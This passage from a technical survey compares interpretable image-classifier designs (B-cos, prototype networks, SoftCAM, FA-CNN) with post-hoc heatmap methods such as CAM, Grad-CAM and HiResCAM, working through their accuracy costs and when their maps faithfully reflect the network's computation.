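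Djoumessi and Berens write that the 16 by 16 grid SoftCAM inherits from its backbone limits it on tasks that need precision at the level of single lesions or pixels.

### B-cos: the whole network as one weighted sum

BagNet and SoftCAM make the network's last step easy to follow but leave the earlier layers unchanged. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) wanted a map that accounts for every layer, down to the pixels.

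They changed the basic operation of a neural network. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the products. The result equals the length of x times the length of w times the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

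B-cos(x; w) = |x| × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ × sign(cos(x, w))

With B = 1, this is an ordinary unit with weights of length 1. With B = 2, an input with a cosine of 0.9 produces an output of 0.81 times its length, and one with a cosine of 0.3 produces 0.09 times its length, so a threefold difference becomes ninefold. A unit can give a large output only if its weights closely resemble its input. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, so it pushes the weights in every layer to resemble the patterns that distinguish the classes.

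The explanation comes from a piece of algebra. For any one image, all the cosines have definite values. Each layer therefore multiplies its input by a fixed table of weights, and multiplying the tables of successive layers together gives a single table, W(x), that leads straight from pixels to logits:

logit(c) = Σₚ W(x)(c, p) × xₚ

Each term in this sum is the contribution of one pixel value, and the terms add up to exactly the logit. The cosines, and therefore the table, change with each image. The map has the same resolution as the photograph, so it doesn't need to be enlarged, unlike SoftCAM's 16 by 16 cells.

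Ordinary networks with ReLU steps also reduce to a weighted sum for each image, but their weights look like noise to a person, which is why the weights have to be forced to resemble the input. They also have biases, constants that each layer adds whatever the picture shows, which can't be assigned to any pixel. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of biases in small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. With some common types of layer, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest-scoring classes. A map that left them out would have missed most of the reason why one class scored higher than the other, so Böhle and colleagues removed all biases from their convolutional networks.

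Some of the networks then learned a substitute. They drew strong positive evidence for every class from the borders of the image, which are always present, and used the object to subtract evidence from the wrong classes. The contribution maps showed this accurately, but their bright borders meant nothing to a human viewer. Böhle and colleagues fixed this by changing the training target so that pushing the evidence for wrong classes far below zero no longer helped in training. A map can therefore describe the computation exactly and still be of little use until someone changes the computation.

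The method also extends to vision transformers. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, and the weights are fixed for a given image, so the layer is one more matrix to multiply. Position is harder to handle. A transformer has no built-in record of where a patch came from, so designers usually add learned numbers to each token to supply it. Those numbers are not part of the image, so the pixels' contributions no longer add up to the logit. Böhle, Singh and colleagues accepted this gap and found that it did not harm the maps. In *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023) instead let position influence the attention weights, which keeps the model's output a weighted sum of its input. They report that this also made their transformers considerably more accurate.

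Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of compute. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) showed how to convert an existing one. The method first rewrites the network as a B-cos network with B = 1 and its biases intact, which leaves its outputs unchanged. B-cos networks receive six colour channels, red, green and blue plus the inverse of each, because a black pixel would otherwise enter as zero and could never contribute. To accommodate the extra channels, the method halves the first layer's weights and gives the inverse channels the same halved weights with opposite signs, which keeps the total the same.

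They then set B to 2, deleted the biases and trained the network further to recover its accuracy. Deleting the biases was essential. To test a converted ResNet-18, they arranged pictures in grids and measured what share of the positive evidence for a class fell on the picture of that class. The share was 47 per cent with biases and 88 per cent without, at almost the same accuracy.

Converting an existing network into a B-cos network takes much less compute than training one from scratch, but the resulting explanations apply to the new network rather than the original. Rebuilding a network for CAM has the same drawback.

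### Prototypes and reserved channels

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a picture with learned examples called prototypes. As *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes it, a standard backbone turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell holds a list of numbers, and each prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet measures how close each cell is to each prototype, which produces a similarity map for each prototype, and a final layer adds up the weighted similarities for each class. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains that the software illustrates each prototype with the closest patch from the training images. On photographs of 200 bird species, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the network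 could justify the label "clay-colored sparrow" by matching the bird's head and wing bars to those of sparrows in the training images. This gives the user a reason as well as a location, which no heatmap does. However, Brendel and Bethge object that two patches can be close in the network's numbers without sharing anything a person would recognise, and the 2020 paper adds a method to explain the prototypes themselves. A later variant, ProtoBagNet, at least ensures that the location is accurate by combining prototypes with BagNet's small receptive fields.

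FA-CNN, which Farvardin and Chapman (2026) introduced in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, has no weights in its head. For 100 classes, its last layer has 600 feature maps, six reserved for each class. The score for "stork" is the average of the six stork maps over all positions. Averaging the same maps cell by cell gives the evidence map, which Farvardin and Chapman prove is identical to Grad-CAM's. In an ordinary network, channel 5 in one layer has little to do with channel 5 in the next. To make the earlier layers readable too, FA-CNN limits how much each layer can change the one before it. Layer L keeps a share of 1 − 1/L of the previous values and adds new values no larger than 1/L, so a viewer can follow the stork maps through the network and see the grass in the background fade out after about the ninth layer. The drawback is that all values are zero or positive, so the maps can't show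 evidence against a class.

### What the map costs in accuracy

The table compares each design with an ordinary network, using results from Brendel and Bethge, Djoumessi and Berens, Böhle, Singh and colleagues, and Farvardin and Chapman. Figures are percentages of correct answers. For BagNet, an answer is correct if the right label is among the five best guesses, and for the others, only if it is the best guess.

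| Classifier | Test | With built-in map | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet | 87.6 | 90.1 (VGG-16) |
| BagNet-17 | ImageNet | 80.5 | About the same (AlexNet) |
| SoftCAM ResNet-50 | Retina photographs | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| SoftCAM ResNet-50 | Chest X-rays | 94.2 | 95.3 |
| SoftCAM VGG-16 | Retina photographs | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| SoftCAM VGG-16 | Chest X-rays | 95.7 | 95.2 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 90 epochs | 75.9 | 76.1 |
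| B-cos ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 600 epochs | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny | ImageNet, 600 epochs | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| B-cos ViT-Tiny | ImageNet, 90 epochs | 60.0 | 70.3 |
| B-cos ViT-Large | ImageNet, 90 epochs | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| FA-CNN | 100 ImageNet classes | 81.8 | 83.4 (ResNet-18) |

BagNet's result surprised many people because the model is restricted to such small patches of the image. A patch of 33 by 33 pixels is about 2 per cent of the picture, and one of 17 by 17 is about half a per cent. Even so, BagNet-33 makes only about a quarter more errors than VGG-16, though Brendel and Bethge give the VGG-16 figure in a different experiment, apparently on the same measure. They recommend BagNet where it is worth giving up some accuracy for interpretability, a more modest claim than Rudin's.

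SoftCAM's results with ResNet-50, which look like the best evidence that a built-in map doesn't reduce accuracy, are weaker evidence than they seem. Without a penalty, a SoftCAM ResNet-50 only swaps the order of averaging and weighting, so it can compute exactly what an ordinary ResNet-50 can. We should therefore expect the two to be equally accurate on retina photographs, as they were. The built-in map can't explain the gap in accuracy on chest X-rays either. That gap is about 25 images in a test set of roughly 2,200, and two training runs of the same network could plausibly differ by that much.

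The VGG-16 results are more informative because SoftCAM really does change that network, and accuracy rose slightly on both tasks. The lasso penalty is also a real restriction, yet with it ResNet-50 scored 89.5 per cent on retina photographs and 94.1 per cent on chest X-rays, a small loss at most. However, Djoumessi and Berens chose the strongest penalty that did no significant harm on a separate set of images, so they had ruled out a large loss in advance. The results show that some useful amount of sparsity was possible with little loss of accuracy on these datasets, but they don't show that the loss would stay small with any amount.

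How much accuracy B-cos networks lose depends heavily on the architecture, model size and training schedule. The 0.2-point difference for ResNet-50 comes from a standard 90-epoch schedule. A longer, more elaborate schedule improves both versions, but it improves the ordinary one more and widens the gap to 1.4 points. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, loses 4 to 5 points. Böhle and colleagues point out that other researchers had carefully tuned the long schedule for ordinary ConvNeXt networks. They expect B-cos versions to catch up with similar effort, but this remains a prediction. Small vision transformers lose a great deal of accuracy, while large ones lose almost none.

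Part of the accuracy loss comes from giving up biases. When Böhle and colleagues also trained the ordinary networks without biases, the gap mostly disappeared, and the B-cos ResNet-50 came out 2.4 points ahead. This helps explain the loss, but someone choosing a network would still compare the B-cos network with the best ordinary one available, rather than with one trained without biases.

Arya and colleagues tested twelve converted networks, which were on average 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch and reached the same accuracy about five times as fast. Five of the twelve also beat the ordinary networks they started from. A converted ResNet-50 scored 76.5 per cent against the original's 76.1, though some of that gain may come from the additional training. Converting a stronger ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy from 80.9 per cent to 77.3. After conversion, CLIP,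 a model that matches pictures with text, kept much but not all of its ability to recognise classes it had not been trained on.

FA-CNN beat ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 by 4 to 5 points on the 100 ImageNet classes when all three had the same minimal training. ResNets usually get better training, and with a standard recipe they beat FA-CNN by 1 to 2 points. This second comparison is fairer for someone choosing a network.

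Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off, and criticises a well-known type of chart, using an example from the US defence research agency DARPA, that draws the trade-off as a smooth curve without any data behind it. The results for images support the criticism of the chart. BagNet, SoftCAM and B-cos do not fit on a single curve, because each restricts a network in a different way and the effect on accuracy depends on what the restriction rules out. Moving an averaging step does not reduce accuracy, but limiting a network to small patches reduces it by several points because some objects are hard to recognise from fragments.

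Within one family of networks, though, clearer maps can come with lower accuracy. Böhle and colleagues trained a small B-cos network on CIFAR-10 with several values of B. As B rose from 1.25 to 2.5, the maps became better at picking out the right object, but accuracy fell slightly, from 93.8 to 92.4 per cent.

Rudin also argues that a comparison on a fixed dataset misses the main benefit of an interpretable model. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other, but understanding the results led the team to correct faults in the data and improve performance significantly. Selvaraju and colleagues, though, used a post-hoc map to help repair their doctor-and-nurse classifier, so post-hoc maps can bring the same benefit if they are accurate enough to reveal the fault.

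Rudin's proposed rule would therefore affect image classifiers very unevenly. A company that sells a plain ResNet-50 for reading retina photographs would have to switch to something like SoftCAM, which would require changing a few lines of code and retraining. A company that sells a product based on ConvNeXt could keep its model by citing a gap of 4 or 5 points on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 with long training, a regulator would have to decide whether 79.5 per cent is the same level of performance as 80.9.

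## When the post-hoc map and the built-in map are the same

A pooled linear head gives the same logits whether it averages the feature maps before or after weighting them. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages first and a self-explaining one weights first, so for networks of this kind the post-hoc map and the built-in map are the same.

To see why, write out the mean in the formula for the logit, with Z for the number of cells:

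logit(c) = b(c) + Σₖ w(k, c) × (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The weight w(k, c) is the same for every position, so it can move inside the sum over cells. The order of the two sums doesn't matter either, which gives:

logit(c) = b(c) + (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ w(k, c) × Aₖ(i, j) ]

The expression in square brackets is CAM's value for cell (i, j). The logit is therefore the mean of the CAM plus the constant b(c). SoftCAM's evidence map is the CAM with b(c) added to every cell.

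On such a head, Grad-CAM's weights are CAM's weights divided by Z, the number of cells in a feature map, because a small increase in one cell raises the map's mean by only 1/Z of that increase. Before its ReLU, Grad-CAM's map is therefore the CAM divided by Z, which is 256 for a 16 by 16 grid. Selvaraju and colleagues prove this in an appendix and point out that the factor disappears when software rescales the map for display.

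Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove that HiResCAM, which skips the averaging of gradients, also gives the same map. They name ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as networks where all three methods coincide. To compare HiResCAM with Grad-CAM in experiments, they had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, because the two methods give identical maps on the usual versions.

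Researchers were swapping the order of pooling and weighting well before SoftCAM. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) describes a "CAM layer" that applies the weights before pooling. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation by Pixel-to-Prototype Contrast* (2021) calls this approach theoretically equivalent to CAM and more convenient. *Bridging the Gap between Model Explanations in Partially Annotated Multi-label Classification* (2023) reorders the last two layers so that the forward pass produces the map.

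### The identity in four cells

Suppose a network has two 2-by-2 feature maps. For the class "train", the first map has a weight of 1, the second has a weight of −1, and the bias is 0.5.

| Grid | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 (weight 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature map 2 (weight −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| CAM | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
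| Built-in evidence map, with bias | 4.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM before its ReLU | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM after its ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

An ordinary network averages first, gets 1 and 1, and computes 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. A network with a built-in map weights first, gets the fourth row of numbers, and averages them, which also gives 0.5.

After the ReLU, only the top-left cell of Grad-CAM's map is visible. The evidence in the other two cells cancels that cell's evidence exactly, so the whole logit comes from the bias, but a viewer would conclude that something in the top-left corner made the network answer "train". Built-in maps can mislead in the same way if someone clips them for display. The identity holds for the full grid, including its negative values, which a heatmap in warm colours rarely shows.

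The bias causes a smaller discrepancy. Neither feature map responds in the bottom-right cell, so CAM is zero there, but the built-in map is 0.5, which would show up as a faint glow after clipping. The bias doesn't correspond to any location in the image, so CAM is arguably the better map in this case.

### TTE-CAM: converting a trained network

In *TTE-CAM*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) applied the identity to two already trained ResNet-50s, one for detecting diabetic eye disease in retina (fundus) photographs and one for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. In each network, they removed the pooling step, copied the linear layer's weights into a 1 by 1 convolution, and averaged each resulting map, without any retraining. Accuracy didn't change on either task. The algebra guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that they did the conversion correctly.

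They then compared the new maps with post-hoc maps on precision and a deletion score. For retina photographs, precision is the share of a map's ten highest-ranked patches that overlap a lesion marked by clinicians. For X-rays, it is the share of the positive evidence that lies inside the clinicians' boxes. The deletion score comes from masking the ten highest-ranked patches, and a lower score means the model lost more confidence.

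| Map | Retina, precision | Retina, deletion | X-ray, precision | X-ray, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTE-CAM | 0.33 | 0.629 | 0.12 | 0.953 |
| CAM | 0.33 | 0.629 | 0.12 | 0.953 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.39 | 0.629 | 0.13 | 0.953 |
| LayerCAM | 0.31 | 0.644 | 0.12 | 0.955 |
| Score-CAM | 0.28 | 0.668 | 0.13 | 0.959 |

Djoumessi and Berens say their maps are identical to CAM, and the first two rows confirm this. The last two rows should differ from CAM, and they mostly do. LayerCAM keeps only positive gradients, so on a pooled linear head it drops every feature map with a negative weight for the class.

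Grad-CAM's precision of 0.39 on the retina photographs is odd. In theory its map can differ from CAM's only by the ReLU and a constant factor, and a constant factor can't change which patches rank highest. Djoumessi and Berens don't comment on the gap. The two methods' deletion scores are equal to three decimal places on both datasets, which suggests that the maps rank the patches in nearly the same order and that the gap comes from how the precision was calculated.

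One possible cause is the handling of zeros. In the SoftCAM paper, Djoumessi and Berens define this precision as a share of the top "positively activated" regions. A map clipped by the ReLU may have fewer than ten such patches, with all the others tied at zero. The precision then depends on whether the code drops the tied patches or picks some of them arbitrarily. Another possible cause is the software. They took Grad-CAM from one library and Score-CAM and LayerCAM from another, and libraries can differ in whether they clip a map before or after enlarging it. If neighbouring cells have the values 4 and −2, enlarging first gives 1 at the midpoint, but clipping first gives 2.

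Another comparison suggests that the scoring details matter. On chest X-rays, Grad-CAM for a ResNet-50 has a precision of 0.13 in the TTE-CAM paper and 0.525 in the SoftCAM paper, although the dataset, the named measure and the network's accuracy are the same. The two papers presumably calculated the measure differently. The gap between 0.33 and 0.39 is small compared with that difference and with the standard deviation between images, which is 0.28 over just 65 annotated photographs, so it is no reason to doubt the identity or to prefer Grad-CAM.

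### What SoftCAM adds to a ResNet

Without a penalty, a SoftCAM ResNet-50 computes the same function of its weights as an ordinary one and minimises the same loss. If both were trained from the same starting weights, with the images in the same order, they would be identical apart from rounding errors. CAM would then produce the same map for the ordinary network as SoftCAM produces for its own, except that the CAM map would leave out the bias.

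On chest X-rays the maps barely differed, even though Djoumessi and Berens trained their models separately. The table below gives the same precision measure as before, now for X-rays, along with a measure of coverage they call activation sensitivity, which is the total positive evidence inside the clinicians' boxes divided by the area of the boxes.

| Map | ResNet-50, precision | ResNet-50, coverage | VGG-16, precision | VGG-16, coverage |
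|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on the ordinary network | 0.525 | 0.252 | 0.373 | 0.260 |
| SoftCAM, no penalty | 0.526 | 0.251 | 0.461 | 0.355 |
| SoftCAM, ridge penalty | 0.440 | 0.316 | 0.412 | 0.396 |
| SoftCAM, lasso penalty | 0.654 | 0.182 | 0.519 | 0.320 |

For ResNet-50, building the map into the network changed each score by 0.001. The lasso penalty then raised precision by about a quarter, and the ridge penalty raised coverage by about a quarter. So the improvement on this network comes from the penalties, and the new layer by itself adds nothing to CAM.

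In one unexpected result on cross-sectional scans of the retina, unpenalised SoftCAM had a precision of 0.46 for its top 15 patches, while Grad-CAM on the ordinary ResNet-50 had 0.15. The two networks compute the same function, so the architecture can't explain this threefold gap. The two training runs may have produced different weights, or clipped and unclipped maps may again have been scored differently. Either way, the gap shouldn't be counted as a benefit of self-explanation. A fair comparison would have included plain CAM on the same trained network, as the TTE-CAM paper later did.

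The lasso penalty doesn't strictly need the new layer, which only makes the code tidier. A developer could compute the CAM of an ordinary ResNet at every training step and add the penalty on that map to the loss, leaving the pooling where it was.

### Where the identity fails

The swap works because averaging and weighting are both linear, and it fails when a non-linear step comes between them. Suppose a unit in the head receives 2 from one cell and −2 from another and then applies a ReLU. If the network averages first, the unit outputs 0. If it applies the ReLU to each cell first, the outputs are 2 and 0, which average to 1. Changing the order of the steps therefore can't recover an evidence map from a head with several non-linear layers.

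The identity also fails if the network pools by maximum instead of mean. In the four-cell example, the largest values of the two feature maps are 4 and 2, so pooling before weighting gives 4 − 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The largest value in the weighted map is 4, so weighting before pooling gives 4 + 0.5 = 4.5.

VGG-16 has several non-linear layers, and its first dense layer creates a further difficulty. In the standard version, this layer takes 512 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells as a single list of 25,088 numbers, with separate weights for every position, about 103 million in total. Djoumessi and Berens write that they replaced each dense layer with an equivalent 1 by 1 convolution that has the same number of parameters. But a 1 by 1 convolution processes one cell at a time, so for 512 feature maps it would need only about 2 million weights and could not treat the top of the picture differently from the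 bottom. They don't mention the flattened list, so it is unclear how they dealt with it. An exact replacement would be a 7 by 7 convolution, which reduces the 7 by 7 grid to a single cell and leaves no map.

SoftCAM's VGG-16 is thus a different classifier from the original. The last table is consistent with this, since even without a penalty, SoftCAM's precision and coverage are well above those of Grad-CAM on the ordinary VGG-16. Djoumessi and Berens exclude VGG from TTE-CAM because the number of channels must match the number of inputs to the linear layer, and VGG has 512 channels but 25,088 inputs. Draelos and Carin note that for heads with several dense layers, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to highlight only relevant locations.

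The identity doesn't hold for Score-CAM on any head, including ResNet's, because Score-CAM gets its weights from masked images instead of the linear layer. If Score-CAM gave the two feature maps in the example weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its map would have 2.8 in the top-left cell and 0.6 in both of the cells where CAM has −2.

Even on a ResNet, Grad-CAM matches CAM only if the user takes the gradient of the logit with respect to the last convolutional layer. The gradient of the probability also involves the weights of all the other classes, and earlier layers have non-linear steps between them and the logit.

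### What softmax leaves undecided

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, treat the swap as common knowledge but still think CAM is hard to interpret. One reason is that software clips the map's negative values and divides by the maximum before displaying it. The network does neither when it makes a prediction, so the displayed values don't add up to anything it computed. This is a fair criticism of the usual heatmap, but not of the signed grid it is made from.

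Their other objection applies to the grid itself. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every class's map changes the maps but not the probabilities. It can also change which cells are still visible after clipping.

The same freedom extends to the weights. Suppose we add 2 to the weight of the second feature map for every class, including "train", in the example with four cells. For any photograph, this raises the logits of all classes by the same amount, so the network's probabilities stay the same. But the weight for "train" changes from −1 to 1, and the CAM changes from 4, −2, −2 and 0 to 4, 2, 2 and 0, so two cells that counted against "train" now count in its favour.

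A built-in map has the same problem if softmax follows it. Training settles on one version, and a lasso or ridge penalty favours versions with small values, but other versions would account for the probabilities equally well. The difference between two classes' maps, however, stays the same. If "boat" originally had weights of 0 and 1, its map was 0, 2, 2 and 0, and subtracting it from the "train" map gives 4, −4, −4 and 0. After the change, the "boat" map is 0, 6, 6 and 0, but the subtraction gives the same result. These maps are therefore more reliable for answering "why train and not boat?" than for answering "why train?".

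Kim and colleagues respond by changing the network. In their model, CALM, one branch estimates how likely each cell is to contain the decisive cue, and another estimates the probability of each class given a cue in that cell. Multiplying the two gives the map for a class, and adding up the map's cells gives the probability of that class. No constant is left free, and the meaning of each value can be stated in a sentence. The model loses some accuracy, which they attribute to the simpler last step.

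In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) keep the original head for the prediction and train a copy alongside it to supply the map. The copy scores each class separately, without softmax. They report better localisation with no loss of accuracy. On a ResNet, however, this gives up what the identity provides, because the map no longer uses the head weights that produce the prediction.

### Two ways to read the result

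Djoumessi and Berens write that post-hoc maps don't directly drive the output and are therefore unfaithful by definition. They also report that TTE-CAM's maps are identical to CAM's. By the usual definition of faithfulness, these statements can't both be true of CAM on a ResNet, because identical maps must be equally faithful. CAM is exact for these networks. Mucsányi and colleagues make a similar point in their textbook, describing everything after the score map as just a linear model. The criticism that post-hoc maps rely on heuristics still applies to Score-CAM, to Grad-CAM on VGG-16, and to the clipping and rescaling of almost any heatmap.

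The case for an explicit layer is practical. A hospital that buys a classifier with separate heatmap software has to trust that the software reads the right layer and uses the right weights. If the map is a layer of the classifier, a fault that alters the map's mean also alters the prediction, so people are more likely to notice it. An auditor can run the equivalent check on CAM by averaging the grid, adding the bias and comparing the total with the logit, but someone has to think to do it. An explicit layer also makes it easier for developers to penalise or otherwise shape the map during training.

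These advantages help people build and check a network, but they don't make the unpenalised map any more faithful. A hospital that already has a ResNet can get that map without replacing the network.

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) prove in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* that an ordinary convolutional classifier with a pooled linear head is already a prototype-based self-explaining model. The weights for a class serve as its only prototype, and multiplying them with the numbers in a cell measures how similar the two are. The resulting similarity map is the same as the evidence map.

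However, these weights make poor prototypes. Boubekki and Clemmensen trained a ResNet-34 on handwritten digits, ten kinds of everyday object, and 200 species of birds, then measured the cosine between each class's weights and the averaged features of pictures from that class. The cosines were 0.48, 0.46 and 0.51, or angles of about 60 degrees. The weights determine which side of a boundary a picture falls on, and they can do that without resembling any actual picture. A bright cell in a sparrow map therefore contains features that push the score towards "sparrow", but those features may not look much like a typical sparrow's.

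Boubekki and Clemmensen also replaced the linear layer with averages of real data. They clustered the training pictures in each class, used the centre of each cluster as a prototype, and gave a new picture the class of the nearest prototype. With one prototype per class, the cosines rose to between 0.79 and 0.93. With several per class, accuracy fell only slightly, from 79.1 to 78.6 per cent on the birds and from 86.1 to 85.6 on the objects. When they compared single cells instead of whole pictures, and added features from two earlier blocks of layers to get finer maps, accuracy on the birds dropped to 52.8 per cent.

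## Whether post-hoc maps mark regions the network did not use

Critics say post-hoc maps can highlight parts of a picture that had no effect on the answer. Grad-CAM avoids this when the network has a pooled linear head, because that head gives every position in a feature map the same weight. It may not avoid it with other heads. VGG-16's first dense layer, for example, has a separate weight for each position, so it can respond to wheels at the top of the picture and ignore wheels at the bottom. Grad-CAM still gives the whole feature map a single weight, so it can highlight the wheels at the bottom too.

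### The fault in four cells

In one example network, the last convolutional layer produces a single 2 by 2 feature map. A linear layer with no bias and a separate weight for each cell turns this map into a score.

| Grid | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Weights of the head | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True contribution to the score | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
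| Grad-CAM | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The score is 6, and all of it comes from the top left. Because the head is linear, the gradient in each cell is that cell's weight. Grad-CAM averages 2, 0, 0 and 0 to get 0.5, then multiplies the whole feature map by 0.5. Both corners get a value of 1.5, so a viewer would conclude that they mattered equally.

The error is worse if the head's weight for the bottom right is −1, so that this corner lowers the score by 3. The average gradient is then 0.25, and Grad-CAM shows 0.75 in both corners, wrongly marking the bottom right as evidence for the class. The final ReLU doesn't remove this value because it is positive.

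Draelos and Carin point out that, in general, once the gradients are averaged, each channel adds either its own pattern of light and dark to the map or the exact reverse. A single weight can't strengthen one cell and flip the sign of another, even if the separate gradients would.

### HiResCAM: each cell keeps its own gradient

Their remedy, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each cell's value by that cell's own gradient and adds up the channels:

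map(i, j) = Σₖ ∂logit(c)/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

In the example this gives 6, 0, 0 and 0, which are the true contributions. Draelos and Carin prove that the same holds for any network that ends in one linear layer, with or without pooling. Without pooling, such a layer has a weight w(k, i, j, c) for every channel, position and class, and the logit is:

logit(c) = b(c) + Σₖ Σᵢⱼ w(k, i, j, c) × Aₖ(i, j)

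The gradient with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is w(k, i, j, c), so HiResCAM's value for a cell is that cell's contribution to this sum. The map's values and the bias add up to the logit. Draelos and Carin compare this with an ordinary regression, where each coefficient times its input gives that input's contribution to the prediction.

The proof also weakens Cai's argument for averaging, that single gradients can be noisy. In this kind of network, the gradients are the weights the network uses to compute its score, however irregular they look.

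Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on photographs, using their versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling. They trained the networks on 7,087 PASCAL VOC images and tested them on 1,449 others. For each of 20 classes, they measured the distance between each method's map and the true contributions. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, because the proof shows that its map is identical to the true contributions. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet, so its maps do depart from the computation in trained networks. The researchers give no distance for a random map, which makes it harder to say how badly Grad-CAM would mislead a viewer.

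Grad-CAM nevertheless matched human-drawn object outlines slightly better than HiResCAM did. On the ResNet, its overlap score (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 31.8 per cent, compared with 29.1 for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet, the scores were 29.4 and 28.9.

The researchers also showed 42 crowd workers pairs of maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, for 250 combinations of image and class, without saying which method had made which map. Five workers judged each pair on three questions. They more often rated Grad-CAM's map as smoother or rounder in all 20 classes, as larger in 16, and as more focused on the object in 18. For sofas, 80 per cent of answers named Grad-CAM's map as more focused and 13 per cent named HiResCAM's. For potted plants, workers chose HiResCAM's map more often on both size and focus.

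So people mostly thought the less faithful map was better at highlighting the right part of the image. A user who picks a heatmap method by eye would probably pick Grad-CAM here and be wrong about what the network did.

Draelos and Carin suggest that HiResCAM's low overlap scores reveal something about the networks, namely that they relied partly on backgrounds and on objects that tend to appear together. That is possible, but a network that recognised dogs by their noses alone would also have a low overlap. (They themselves mention that classifiers tend to focus on small, distinctive parts.)

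For two lung abnormalities in chest scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM on the same network and scan highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist might have dismissed a sound classifier because of the Grad-CAM map. These are selected cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which part of the correct heatmap is known in advance. They removed VGG-16's last pooling layer, which left a final grid of 14 by 14 cells. They then permanently zeroed all the weights linking the bottom nine rows of the grid to the first dense layer, so those rows cannot affect the score.

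The part of the photograph that can't affect the score is smaller than nine rows out of 14, because cells in the top five rows have receptive fields that extend downwards. Tracing these fields back through the layers showed that it covers the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the picture. After training on ImageNet, the network's best guess was right 66.5 per cent of the time, against 71.5 per cent for the same design without the wall. The right answer was among the five best guesses 87.0 per cent of the time with the wall and 90.4 per cent without it.

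The researchers then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one picture per kind of animal. For the STACK-MIX set, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to a bottom strip from another of the same class. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on top of another of its kind, then cropped the result so that the lower animal lay mostly in the unused strip. Because the network does not use this strip, any brightness a heatmap shows there is an error.

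They measured the error by squaring every value in the enlarged map, adding up the squares in the strip, dividing by the total for the whole map and taking the square root. The table gives the averages in per cent.

| Method | Source of the weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Each cell's own gradient | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | Scores of masked images | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score when the feature map is removed | 21.0 | 20.8 |
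| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, weighted by activity | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients with higher-order terms | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for the mask that maximises the score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | Dominant pattern in the feature maps | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Each percentage is the square root of the share of a map's squared brightness that falls in the strip, not a share of area or total brightness. A uniform map would score 49 per cent, because the strip covers 24 per cent of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. EigenCAM therefore did no better than a uniform map, which makes sense for a method that ignores the class score. Grad-CAM's 22.7 per cent means that roughly 5 per cent of the squared brightness was in the strip, which is a definite error but a much smaller one than the figure suggests.

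Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also make this error, although they test how each feature map affects the score rather than using gradients. If the network recognises the upper animal by its fur, a feature map that responds to fur should get a large weight. But that feature map also responds to the lower animal's fur, so the heatmap highlights both animals. Better weights can't fix this as long as each feature map has only one.

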